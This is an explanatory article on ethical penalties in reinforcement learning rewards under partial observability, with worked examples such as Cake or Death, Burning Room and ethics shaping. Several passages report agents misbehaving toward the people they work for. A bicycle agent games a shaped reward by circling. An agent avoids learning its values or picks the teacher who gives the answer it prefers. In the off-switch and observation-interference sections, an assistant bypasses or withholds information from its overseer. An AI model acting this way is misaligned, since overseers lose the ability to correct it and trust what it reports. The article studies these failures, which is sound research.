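# Ethical penalties in reward functions under partial observability, and whether rewards can encode norms

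## Rewards, hidden states and added penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a character in a game, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens at each step. A designer who also wants the agent to behave ethically can add an ethical penalty, which is a negative reward for conduct that the designer judges to breach a norm. A norm is a standard that obliges, forbids or permits conduct, often under conditions and with exceptions. For example, a designer might try to encode the norm "Do not wake a sleeping person unless the building is on fire" by subtracting ten from the reward whenever the agent wakes someone. How well a penalty captures the norm is an open question in each case.

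Researchers commonly modify the reward function to get ethical behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review of work published before January 2024, lists 22 works that do this and eight that modify the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It places only two works under models in which the agent cannot see the full state of its world.

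In many situations with ethical stakes, part of the state is hidden. A robot may not know whether a room is occupied, and the supervisor who rewards it may not know whether the robot woke anyone. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman argued in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016) that an agent cannot fully know the state in the real world, especially when people's desires and beliefs are relevant to the decision.

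### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the current state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the designer has included them in the state.

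A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29 now. The optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The optimal policy therefore picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

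A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same components, but the agent can't see the state directly. After each action it receives an observation o that gives only partial information about the state. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Acting on the latest observation alone works badly. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a robot in an office building would then behave identically at every corner that looks the same. The agent therefore needs some memory of what it has seen and done.

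The belief is a compressed form of that memory. A belief b is the agent's probability distribution over the states it might be in, given everything it has observed and done, and b(s) is the probability of state s. Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, no further detail about its past would help it earn more reward. A policy in a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions. Abel and colleagues write it as a map from whole observation histories to actions, which serves the same purpose.

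The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It works out where the action would have taken it from each state it might have been in, weighs each destination by how well it fits the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place. At the start, the agent knows only that it is not on the goal. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

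| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The 0.300 for cell 2, for instance, is the one-third chance that the agent started in cell 1 times the 0.9 chance that the move worked. Not seeing the goal rules out cell 3. The remaining entries total 0.667, and dividing each by 0.667 gives the last row. If the agent moves east once more and again sees no goal, its belief that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.736. Repeating this never raises the belief to 1, because moves can fail. A penalty for wrongdoing therefore has to work for an agent that is often fairly sure of its state but seldom certain.

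Abel and colleagues note that finding the optimal policy under partial observability is uncomputable in general over an unlimited horizon, and computable but intractable over a finite one. Real agents therefore approximate the optimal policy, so when an ethically trained agent misbehaves, the reward may be at fault or the agent may have failed to maximise it.

### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy alone

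Adding a penalty to a reward is a form of reward shaping, which adds a term F to the reward function R so that the agent learns from R + F. Most reward shaping has no ethical purpose. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes it as a way to speed up training, typically by giving small rewards for progress when the real reward comes late.

A reward added to guide an agent can lead it away from the intended task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the added reward on each lap.

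The paper that Klassen was presenting explains when a hint stays a hint. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add any reward of the following form without changing which policy is optimal:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, much as a map assigns a height to each place. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential. If it circles back to its starting state, the gains and losses cancel.

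The proof takes a few lines, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for runs of limited length. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₙ. The discounted shaping rewards along the way add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before it makes any choice. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. So shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

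If runs can end, the potential must also be zero wherever they end. Grześ shows that a nonzero final potential can change which outcome an agent prefers. In the example, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, so the agent should prefer the second. With shaping, the first yields 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first for any γ above 10/99. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the right order.

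The guarantee covers the whole ordering of policies, including which ones are optimal, and as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasises, it holds whether or not the potential is sensible. A bad potential can slow learning but does not change that ordering. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the MDP. In a particular task, many other additions are harmless, such as a penalty for something the agent would never do anyway. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

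### Potentials on beliefs

An agent in a POMDP cannot see which state it is in, so it cannot compute that state's potential. But it knows its belief, and the next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the designer can define the potential over beliefs. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), and the potentials cancel in the same way.

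Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) derive the same result differently in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, which models an insect looking for the source of a smell. Shaping changes the value of each action from Q(b, a) to Q(b, a) − Φ(b). Φ(b) depends on the belief and not on the action, so the best action at each belief stays the same. The potential they used decreased with the insect's expected distance from the source.

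Potentials can take more forms when the state is partly hidden than when it is fully visible. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013), which first applied potential-based shaping to agents that plan as they act, distinguishes several kinds. One averages the potentials of the states the agent might be in, weighted by its belief. Another measures how certain the agent is, whatever it is certain about, and a third ranks beliefs by which the agent should reach first. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the averaging kind for an agent that is unsure which stage of a task it has reached.

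Eck and colleagues tested the idea on a benchmark in which an agent on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. It can check a rock before sampling it. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead tended to take the certain 10 for leaving. With a potential that ranked certainty about the rocks ahead of the exit, the agent stayed, checked more rocks and earned much more of the original reward.

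The change in the agent's behaviour is consistent with the theorem, because shaping left the optimal policy unchanged. The planner calculated only a few steps ahead, and the potential was not zero where it stopped. The leftover term γⁿΦ gave the planner information about the future it had not computed, which brought the agent's behaviour closer to the optimal policy.

A bonus that lacks the potential form can change which policy is optimal, even if it is meant only to encourage the agent to gather information. Heinonen and colleagues warn against the intuitive step of rewarding their insect for each whiff it detects, because the insect would then no longer be looking for the fastest route to the source. Similarly, if a robot receives a penalty of 0.5 and a bonus of 1 for each room check, it gains 0.5 every time and has an incentive to keep checking.

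### Why an ethical penalty needs another form

A designer who adds an ethical penalty usually wants the trained agent to act differently than it would without the penalty. Potential-based shaping is designed to prevent such a change. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this kind of shaping cannot change the problem that the reward function defines. For example, if the original reward ranks waking someone above taking a longer route, no potential will reverse that ranking.

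Trying to build such a penalty shows where it fails. Suppose every state in which the robot has woken someone has a potential of −P, and every other state has a potential of zero. The step on which the robot wakes the person then adds γ(−P) − 0, or −γP, to its reward, which looks like a penalty. If the run ends on the next step, the final potential must be zero, so that step adds 0 − (−P), or +P, which is worth γP after discounting and cancels the penalty. If the run instead continues forever with the person still awake, every later step adds (1 − γ)P, and the discounted sum of these rewards is also γP.

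An ethical penalty meant to change the agent's final behaviour therefore cannot be potential-based, and it loses the guarantee that comes with that form. The designer is deliberately changing what is optimal, and no general theorem ensures that the new optimum will be the intended behaviour rather than, for example, riding a bicycle in circles. The penalty may also fail to change behaviour at all, because a deduction that is never refunded can still be too small to affect any decision.

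Potentials do keep a use in ethical training. Where the reward already expresses the norm, a potential can help the agent learn it sooner.

### The sleeping person

Consider a robot that is unsure whether a room is occupied. Taking a shortcut through the room gives it 4 more units of reward than going round. There is a 0.3 probability that someone is asleep inside, in which case entering will wake them and incur a penalty P. The penalty depends on the true state of affairs, so it applies whether or not the robot knew the person was there. A penalty based on what a camera records would be a different penalty.

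Suppose first that the robot cannot check whether the room is occupied. If b is its belief that the room is occupied, entering has an expected value of 4 − bP and going round has a value of 0, so the robot enters if b is below 4/P. Its belief is 0.3. With P = 10, the threshold is 0.4, so the robot enters, for an expected value of 1. With P = 20, the threshold falls to 0.2 and entering has an expected value of −2, so the robot goes round.

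Now suppose the robot can first look through the door, which reduces its reward by 0.5 but is perfectly reliable. If it then enters only when the room is empty, which happens seven times in ten, its expected reward is 0.7 × 4 − 0.5, or 2.3. The size of P doesn't affect this result because the robot never wakes anyone.

| Penalty P | Go round | Enter blind | Look, enter only if empty | Best plan |
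|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | Enter blind |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | Enter blind |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | Look first |
| 20 | 0 | −2 | 2.3 | Look first |

With P at 10 or 20, the best plan is to look first, even though the robot gets no reward for looking itself. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and that an optimal agent weighs both effects of everything it does. The penalty makes the information valuable enough that the robot would give up as much as 1.8 in reward to look first at P = 10, and as much as 2.8 at P = 20.

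The two smaller penalties fail in different ways. At P = 3, the robot would enter even if it knew that someone was asleep, because it would still gain 4 − 3 = 1. At P = 5, it would stay out if it knew that someone was asleep, but it doesn't check, because the information would add only 0.3 to its expected reward and looking subtracts 0.5. An observer who watched this robot only in lit rooms, where it can see everyone, would conclude that it respects people's sleep, but in dark rooms it wakes someone three times in ten. The robot looks only if the penalty exceeds about 5.7. If it cannot look, it stays out only if the penalty exceeds about 13.3.

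Looking is rarely fully reliable, so the robot still has to update its belief about whether someone is in the room. Suppose it overlooks a sleeper one time in five. The room then appears empty with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76, and the robot's belief that someone is there is 0.06/0.76, about 0.08. With a penalty of 20, the threshold is 0.2, so the optimal policy is to enter, and over many runs the robot wakes someone 6% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the threshold drops to 0.04. The robot would then stay out even if the room looked empty, so it doesn't look.

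The fraction 4/P is the risk of waking someone that the designer has implicitly accepted in exchange for a gain of 4. Reducing it to 1% takes a penalty of 400. The accepted risk also rises with the gain, so if the shortcut were worth 40, every threshold would be ten times higher. The norm "do not wake people" does not depend on how much of a hurry one is in. Some norms do depend on the stakes, and a penalty may be a fair model for those, but a designer who sets P on one task and reuses it on another with a different gain changes the accepted risk.

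### Where a penalty can fail

This example involves three questions, and researchers who have tried ethical penalties in practice have encountered all of them. The questions need to be kept separate because a remedy for one does not help with the others.

One question is whether the penalty attaches to the right thing. The designer penalised waking the sleeper, but if the objection is to robots entering bedrooms uninvited, a very quiet robot breaches the norm every night without being penalised. Raising P from 20 to 20,000 would only make the robot quieter. Partial observability gives the designer more ways to get this wrong, since the penalty can depend on what happened, on what the agent believed at the time, or on what somebody later found out.

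Another question, which the calculations above addressed, is whether the penalty is large enough. That depends on how much the agent gains from wrongdoing, how uncertain it is, and how much reward it gives up to check. A penalty can also be too large, as with the robot that avoids rooms that appear empty. A designer who can't find a suitable penalty may prefer to leave the reward unchanged and override the agent's choice of action directly, which is known as policy shaping.

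The last question is whether a reward can express the norm at all. "If you do wake someone, apologise" is an obligation that arises only after a breach, and a robot rewarded for apologising may get more reward by waking people. "Enter only if you were invited" depends on an earlier event, while R(s, a) depends only on the present state and action. A designer can sometimes fix this by adding information to the state, such as a record of past invitations. But then someone has to decide in advance which parts of the past the norm will need, and the agent has to be able to observe them.

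## A robot that does not know what is ethical: Cake or Death and Burning Room

The robot outside the bedroom knew that waking people was wrong but not whether anyone was inside. An agent may also be unsure what is wrong. Abel and colleagues proposed handling both kinds of uncertainty in the same way. They assume that there is one true ethical utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and they make it part of the hidden state of a POMDP. The agent then updates its belief about which candidate function is the true one, just as it would for whether anyone is in the bedroom. It could learn from people's answers to its questions, their demonstrations or their feedback.

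The designer can therefore write down several candidate reward functions and let the agent find out which one applies, instead of committing to a single ethical penalty. Abel and colleagues see this as an advantage over rule-based systems, in which programmers must encode every ethical rule in advance and the system cannot learn new ones.

### Cake or Death

Their first example, Cake or Death, comes from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) and is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right.

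Abel and colleagues turn this into a POMDP with three states. Baking is ethical in *cake*, killing is ethical in *death*, and the problem is over in *end*. Baking in *cake* earns a reward of 1, killing in *death* earns 3, and everything else earns 0. Baking or killing moves the agent to *end*, whereas asking leaves the state unchanged. The companion always answers truthfully.

| Plan | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected utility at even odds |
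|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The optimal policy is to ask and then act on the answer. Asking carries no penalty here, but it takes a step, and this calculation leaves out discounting. With a discount factor γ, asking has a value of 2γ, so it is better than killing immediately only if γ is above 0.75.

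If the agent could not ask, it would kill three people, because an even chance of earning 3 is worth more than an even chance of earning 1. The reward function contains no penalties, so the agent loses no reward by killing wrongly. If the designer added a penalty P for killing when baking is ethical, killing at once would be worth 1.5 − 0.5P, and an agent that could not ask would bake if P were above 2.

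The result also depends on the companion being reliable. If the companion is right only 70% of the time, an agent that hears "cake" believes with probability 0.7 that baking is ethical. Baking is then worth 0.7 and killing is worth 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, so the agent kills three people against the companion's advice. It follows the advice only if the companion is right more than 75% of the time.

### Why the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant

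Armstrong used the Cake or Death problem to show how an agent that learns its values can come to avoid learning them. His agent maximises an average of the candidate utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is correct. Abel and colleagues call this average a meta-utility. As the agent learns, the weights change, and so does the function it maximises.

Armstrong starts with a version that contains an easy mistake. The agent scores its future actions with its present weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If it asks, it expects either to bake one cake, worth 0.5, or to kill three people, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it does not ask, it will kill three people, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

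The remedy is to let the weights depend on the world the agent ends up in, where a world is a full history of what happens. In a world where the companion says "cake", a cake counts for 1. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum post on the problem, calculates that with this correction asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

The agent can still fail in a subtler way if it has worked out that the companion will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake, which is worth 1. If it does not ask, the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5 because nobody has answered, so killing three people is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by not asking, even though it knows what the answer would be.

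To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. He calls this condition "conservation of expected ethics". It must hold given any fact the agent might learn, because a remark like "the moral option is the hard one" can give the agent a reason to avoid information even when cake and death remain equally likely overall. He found it unclear how to build an agent that meets the condition. Instead, he designed one that receives compensation whenever its values change, so it neither resists nor seeks the change. Abel and colleagues object that such an agent has no motive to learn what is ethical.

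In the POMDP, the companion's answer depends on the hidden state. An agent that is certain the answer would be "cake" is therefore already certain that the state is *cake*. Killing is worth 0 to it, and baking is worth 1, whether or not it asks. It cannot keep its old weights by staying silent, because its reward function never changes. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* had similarly argued that if a world includes what the companion would say to a question the agent never asks, then an agent that foresees the answer knows which world it is in.

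More generally, free information cannot lower the expected reward of a single agent that updates its belief correctly. Whatever plan it would have followed in ignorance is still open to it after it hears the answer. If V(b) is the best expected return from belief b, and bₒ is the belief after observation o, then

Σₒ Pr(o) V(bₒ) ≥ V(b)

In Cake or Death, the agent's expected reward is 2 if it asks what is ethical before acting and 1.5 if it acts without asking, so it would accept a penalty of up to 0.5 for asking.

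### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues devised a second problem in which asking lowers the robot's reward. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it, and the robot burns with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire, but the object burns in the meantime with probability 0.05. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the robot or about the object, which could be a can of soda or a beloved pet.

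| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Object safe, short route | 10 |
| Object safe, long route | 6 |
| Object destroyed | −10 |
| Robot destroyed, object matters more | −5 |
| Robot destroyed, robot matters more | −20 |
| Asking which matters more | −0.5 |

Without a fire, the robot should simply take the short route and earn 10. For a room on fire, Abel and colleagues print these values:

| Plan | Robot matters more | Object matters more |
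|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ |

They conclude that the robot should ask first whenever there is a fire, but they give neither a discount factor nor a prior for this problem. The conclusion does not follow if the prior is even. Without discounting, asking is worth −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 5.6, which is still less than the 5.7 for taking the long route.

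Let q be the probability that the object matters more. Without discounting, asking is worth 5.2 + 0.8q and the short route is worth −11 + 17.5q. Asking therefore beats the long route only if q is above about 0.63 and the short route only if q is below about 0.97. Within that range, asking is worth at most about 0.26 more than the next best plan. If the discount factor is below about 0.96, asking is not the best plan for any value of q.

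The printed values also rest on different readings of the reward table. The 5.7 for the long route is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for a destroyed object. With that penalty, 0.05 × 10, the value is 5.2. The 6.5 for the short route is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes that the object reaches the person even when the robot burns. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which assumes that the object is not delivered if the robot burns.

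| Reading, with a fire, an even prior and no discounting | Short route, robot matters more | Short route, object matters more | Long route | Ask | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −11 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | Long route |
| Object arrives even if the robot burns | −4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.35 | Ask |
| Object does not arrive if the robot burns | −11 | −0.5 | 5.2 | 4.7 | Long route |

The last two rows include the penalty for an object that burns while the robot takes the long route. In the last row, the long route is better whatever the person cares about, so the answer would not change the robot's choice and asking only lowers the reward by 0.5.

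The published policy also depends on whether the room is on fire, but the robot has no way to observe this, because its only observations are the person's two possible answers and an empty one. If the robot cannot see the fire and assigns it a 50% chance, then under the published values at an even prior, asking is worth 6.55 and the long route 5.85. Asking becomes more valuable because a robot that knows the object matters more can now risk the short route.

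These corrections do not change the general principle that an optimal agent asks when the answer would raise its expected reward by more than asking would lower it. But whether this robot should ask depends on differences of a few tenths of a unit in numbers that the designers chose for illustration. A designer who wanted robots to consult people in such cases would have to test the result over a range of priors and rewards, or make consultation compulsory.

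The same caution applies to Abel and colleagues' argument that their agent would not carry out horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical, because it avoids gathering information when doing so could incur a very large penalty. The agent weights that penalty by how probable it believes the penalty to be. If it assigns only a 1% probability to an experiment being worth −100, the expected penalty is 1, and it will run the experiment whenever the information is worth more than that.

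### Who lists the candidates

Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses that the designer has listed, so an unlisted utility function keeps a probability of zero whatever the agent observes. Suppose that killing is wrong in Cake or Death, and that baking is wrong too because the person who would eat the cake is diabetic. The agent has no state for this possibility, and the companion has no answer that expresses it. Either permitted answer will still make the agent certain of something false.

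The designer also has to put the candidate utility functions on a common scale. Multiplying one of them by a positive constant does not change how it ranks outcomes and gambles, but it can change what the agent does. If the designer scored three deaths at 0.9 instead of 3 and left the cake at 1, killing at once would be worth 0.45 and baking 0.5, so an agent that could not ask would bake. Neither ethical view determines how its scale compares with the other's.

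Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid the exchange rate by ranking moral theories. Their planner accepts several theories, each with its own measure of outcomes, such as numbers for utilitarianism or kept and broken duties for deontology. Stakeholders choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. The planner counts a possible outcome against a plan if the outcome violates a theory and an alternative plan could have avoided the violation and was less likely to commit it. The preferred plan is the one least likely to end in such an outcome.

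Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Each hour that he waits, he dies with probability 0.6, and his next delivery is two hours away, so he survives the wait with probability 0.16. If he steals, both of them live with probability 0.6, one of them dies with probability 0.3, and both die with probability 0.1. At −10 per death, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting −8.4. A duty not to steal favours waiting, and ranking the theories means the designer doesn't have to express that duty as a number of deaths. But the stakeholders fix the ranking before planning starts, and the planner cannot learn that it is wrong, whereas Abel's agent can at least learn which of its listed candidates is right.

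### Who answers the question

Asking what is ethical helps the agent only if somebody knows the answer. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when teachers conflict. They suggest either making one person responsible for teaching it or having it combine many people's preferences.

*Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, another forum post, shows why the choice of teacher matters. The agent can ask any of 100 people called Harry, who all answer "cake", or one called Gertrude, who answers "death". Because killing is the easier way to score, an agent that treats any single answer as final does best by asking Gertrude.

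*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same problem using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor yields 1 under the doctor's. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the answer from whichever parent is asked determines the child's reward function, the child chooses that function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it.

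A utility function in the hidden state of a POMDP has this form, so Abel's agent cannot gain by seeking out the answers it prefers. But to put the child's problem into this form, the designer must first decide which career is right when the parents disagree, and how strongly each parent's answer counts as evidence of the right career. The observation function then contains a judgement about moral authority that the agent cannot revise by asking.

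### When the person is also a player

In Cake or Death, the companion only answers questions. In an assistance game, the person is a second player who shares the assistant's reward function. Only the person knows that function at the start, so the assistant has a reason to ask and the person has a reason to teach. If the person's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best policy again means solving a POMDP.

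An assistant can fail to learn the right goal even when that goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape that the person wants, but one of two equally sensible moves for the other shape. A side move therefore favours the right shape by only two to one. If the robot's prior belief in the right shape is b, its new belief is

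2b ÷ (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this stays below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. The robot errs because it assumes the person moves as if working alone. A robot that expects people to choose moves partly to inform it would take the side move as a signal and complete the right shape.

Hidden information can also give an assistant a reason not to consult the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that an assistant unsure of a rational person's preferences can always do best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. Their result assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. Only the person knows which of two versions of the operating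 system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that fully shares the person's goals bypasses the person half the time. If the assistant could report which code it had, the person could make every decision and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues warn that a partial remedy, such as giving the person more information, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

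The result that information never hurts also needs qualifying when there are two players. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take an action that hides information from the person, even when an otherwise equivalent action would not, because its choice of what to hide can convey something else that only it knows. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not hide information, although the person may then have to communicate in an unnatural code. An assistant may also hide information from a person who picks the best immediate outcome, because the person's choice then reveals their preferences. This reason disappears once the person can state their preferences directly.

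### How hard the problem is to solve

All these results concern optimal agents, and even in small POMDPs the number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Both of Abel's problems have three actions and three observations. A four-step policy must specify an action for each of 40 possible observation histories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), so there are 3⁴⁰ policies, or about 12 billion billion. Good algorithms avoid checking them one by one, but finding an optimal policy is still intractable in general, and adding a second player makes it harder. According to Emmons and colleagues, finding an optimal pair of policies in a partially observable assistance game is NEXP-hard in general, so no efficient method works in every case.

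Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, finds similar obstacles across consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based approaches and concludes that perfect moral machines, meaning ones that always find the optimum, are impossible. His argument leaves room for good approximations. Abel and colleagues hoped for approximate solvers with a guaranteed limit on the error. Such a guarantee helps less when the alternatives have similar returns. In Burning Room, with the printed values and an even prior, a solver guaranteed to come within 0.2 of the best return could recommend either asking or the long route.

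Approximation has gone much further in assistance games whose goals do not involve ethics. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plans. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect block subtracts 1. Even the best-tuned version of a standard learning algorithm built only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues believe this penalty taught the assistant to do almost nothing, because the clearest signal early in training was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost reward.

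In their own algorithm, a neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. This assistant built 27% of the house, cut the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158, and raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80%. It also saved real players a significant number of actions. The researchers could draw the possible goals from a dataset of houses, and they trained the assistant with a model of how people build. To train an ethical assistant the same way, a designer would need a comparable collection of ethical utility functions and a model of how people express them.

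## Penalties learned from human behaviour: the ethics shaping experiments

Asking people what is ethical takes up their time, and the designer still has to list the possible answers in advance. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) proposed ethics shaping, which derives ethical penalties from records of what people already do. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve. If nearly everyone steps around a sleeping baby, a robot that walks over one is probably doing wrong, even if its designer never anticipated the situation.

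The usual way to learn from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain what people did. A shopping robot trained this way would need many recordings of people shopping well. Wu and Lin wanted to use data that is easier to collect, such as recordings of people wandering around a commercial district. The people's goals should vary, so that the robot does not learn the habits of one activity as ethics.

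### How ethics shaping works

The data consist of states and the actions that people took in them. For each state, the method turns the counts into a human policy, using a formula that Griffith and colleagues (2013) devised for people's judgements of whether an action was right. If every recorded action counts as a vote for that action, the formula reduces to

Pr_H(a | s) ∝ (C ÷ (1 − C))^n(s, a)

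Here n(s, a) is the number of times people took action a in state s, and C is the confidence placed in each record. Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, so each additional record makes an action 19 times as likely.

The agent has its own policy, Pr_Q, which favours actions with a higher estimated return. To compare the two, the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions for which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula:

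D(s) = Σₐ Pr_Q(a | s) × ln(Pr_Q(a | s) ÷ Pr_H(a | s))

The divergence is zero if the policies match, and large if the agent often does something that people almost never do. The agent then receives an extra reward H(s, a) on top of its task reward:

| Condition | H(s, a) |
|---|---|
| People almost never take the action (Pr_H < τₙ), and the agent takes it more often than they do | −cₙ × D(s) |
| People almost always take the action (Pr_H > τₚ), and the agent takes it less often than they do | +cₚ × D(s) |
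| Anything else | 0 |

The threshold τₙ is close to zero, and τₚ is a high probability. The designer chooses cₙ and cₚ to set the weight of penalties and rewards. H is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is optimal.

For example, a robot has a sleeping baby on its right, and the milk it is trying to reach is further up and to the right. The records for this spot contain one move up, one down, one left and none to the right. The human policy therefore assigns probability 19/58 (0.328) to each recorded move and 1/58 (0.017) to moving right. The robot moves right with probability 0.6, up with probability 0.3, and left and down with probability 0.05 each. The divergence is 1.92, so with τₙ at 0.05 and cₙ at 1, moving right incurs a penalty of 1.92.

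If the robot learns to move right only 10% of the time, up 70%, and down and left 10% each, the penalty falls to 0.47. It disappears once the robot moves right less often than the human policy. The extra reward therefore changes as the robot learns, unlike the fixed penalty P for waking a sleeper. It also depends on harmless differences between the two policies, because the robot's preference for up over down or left adds to the divergence.

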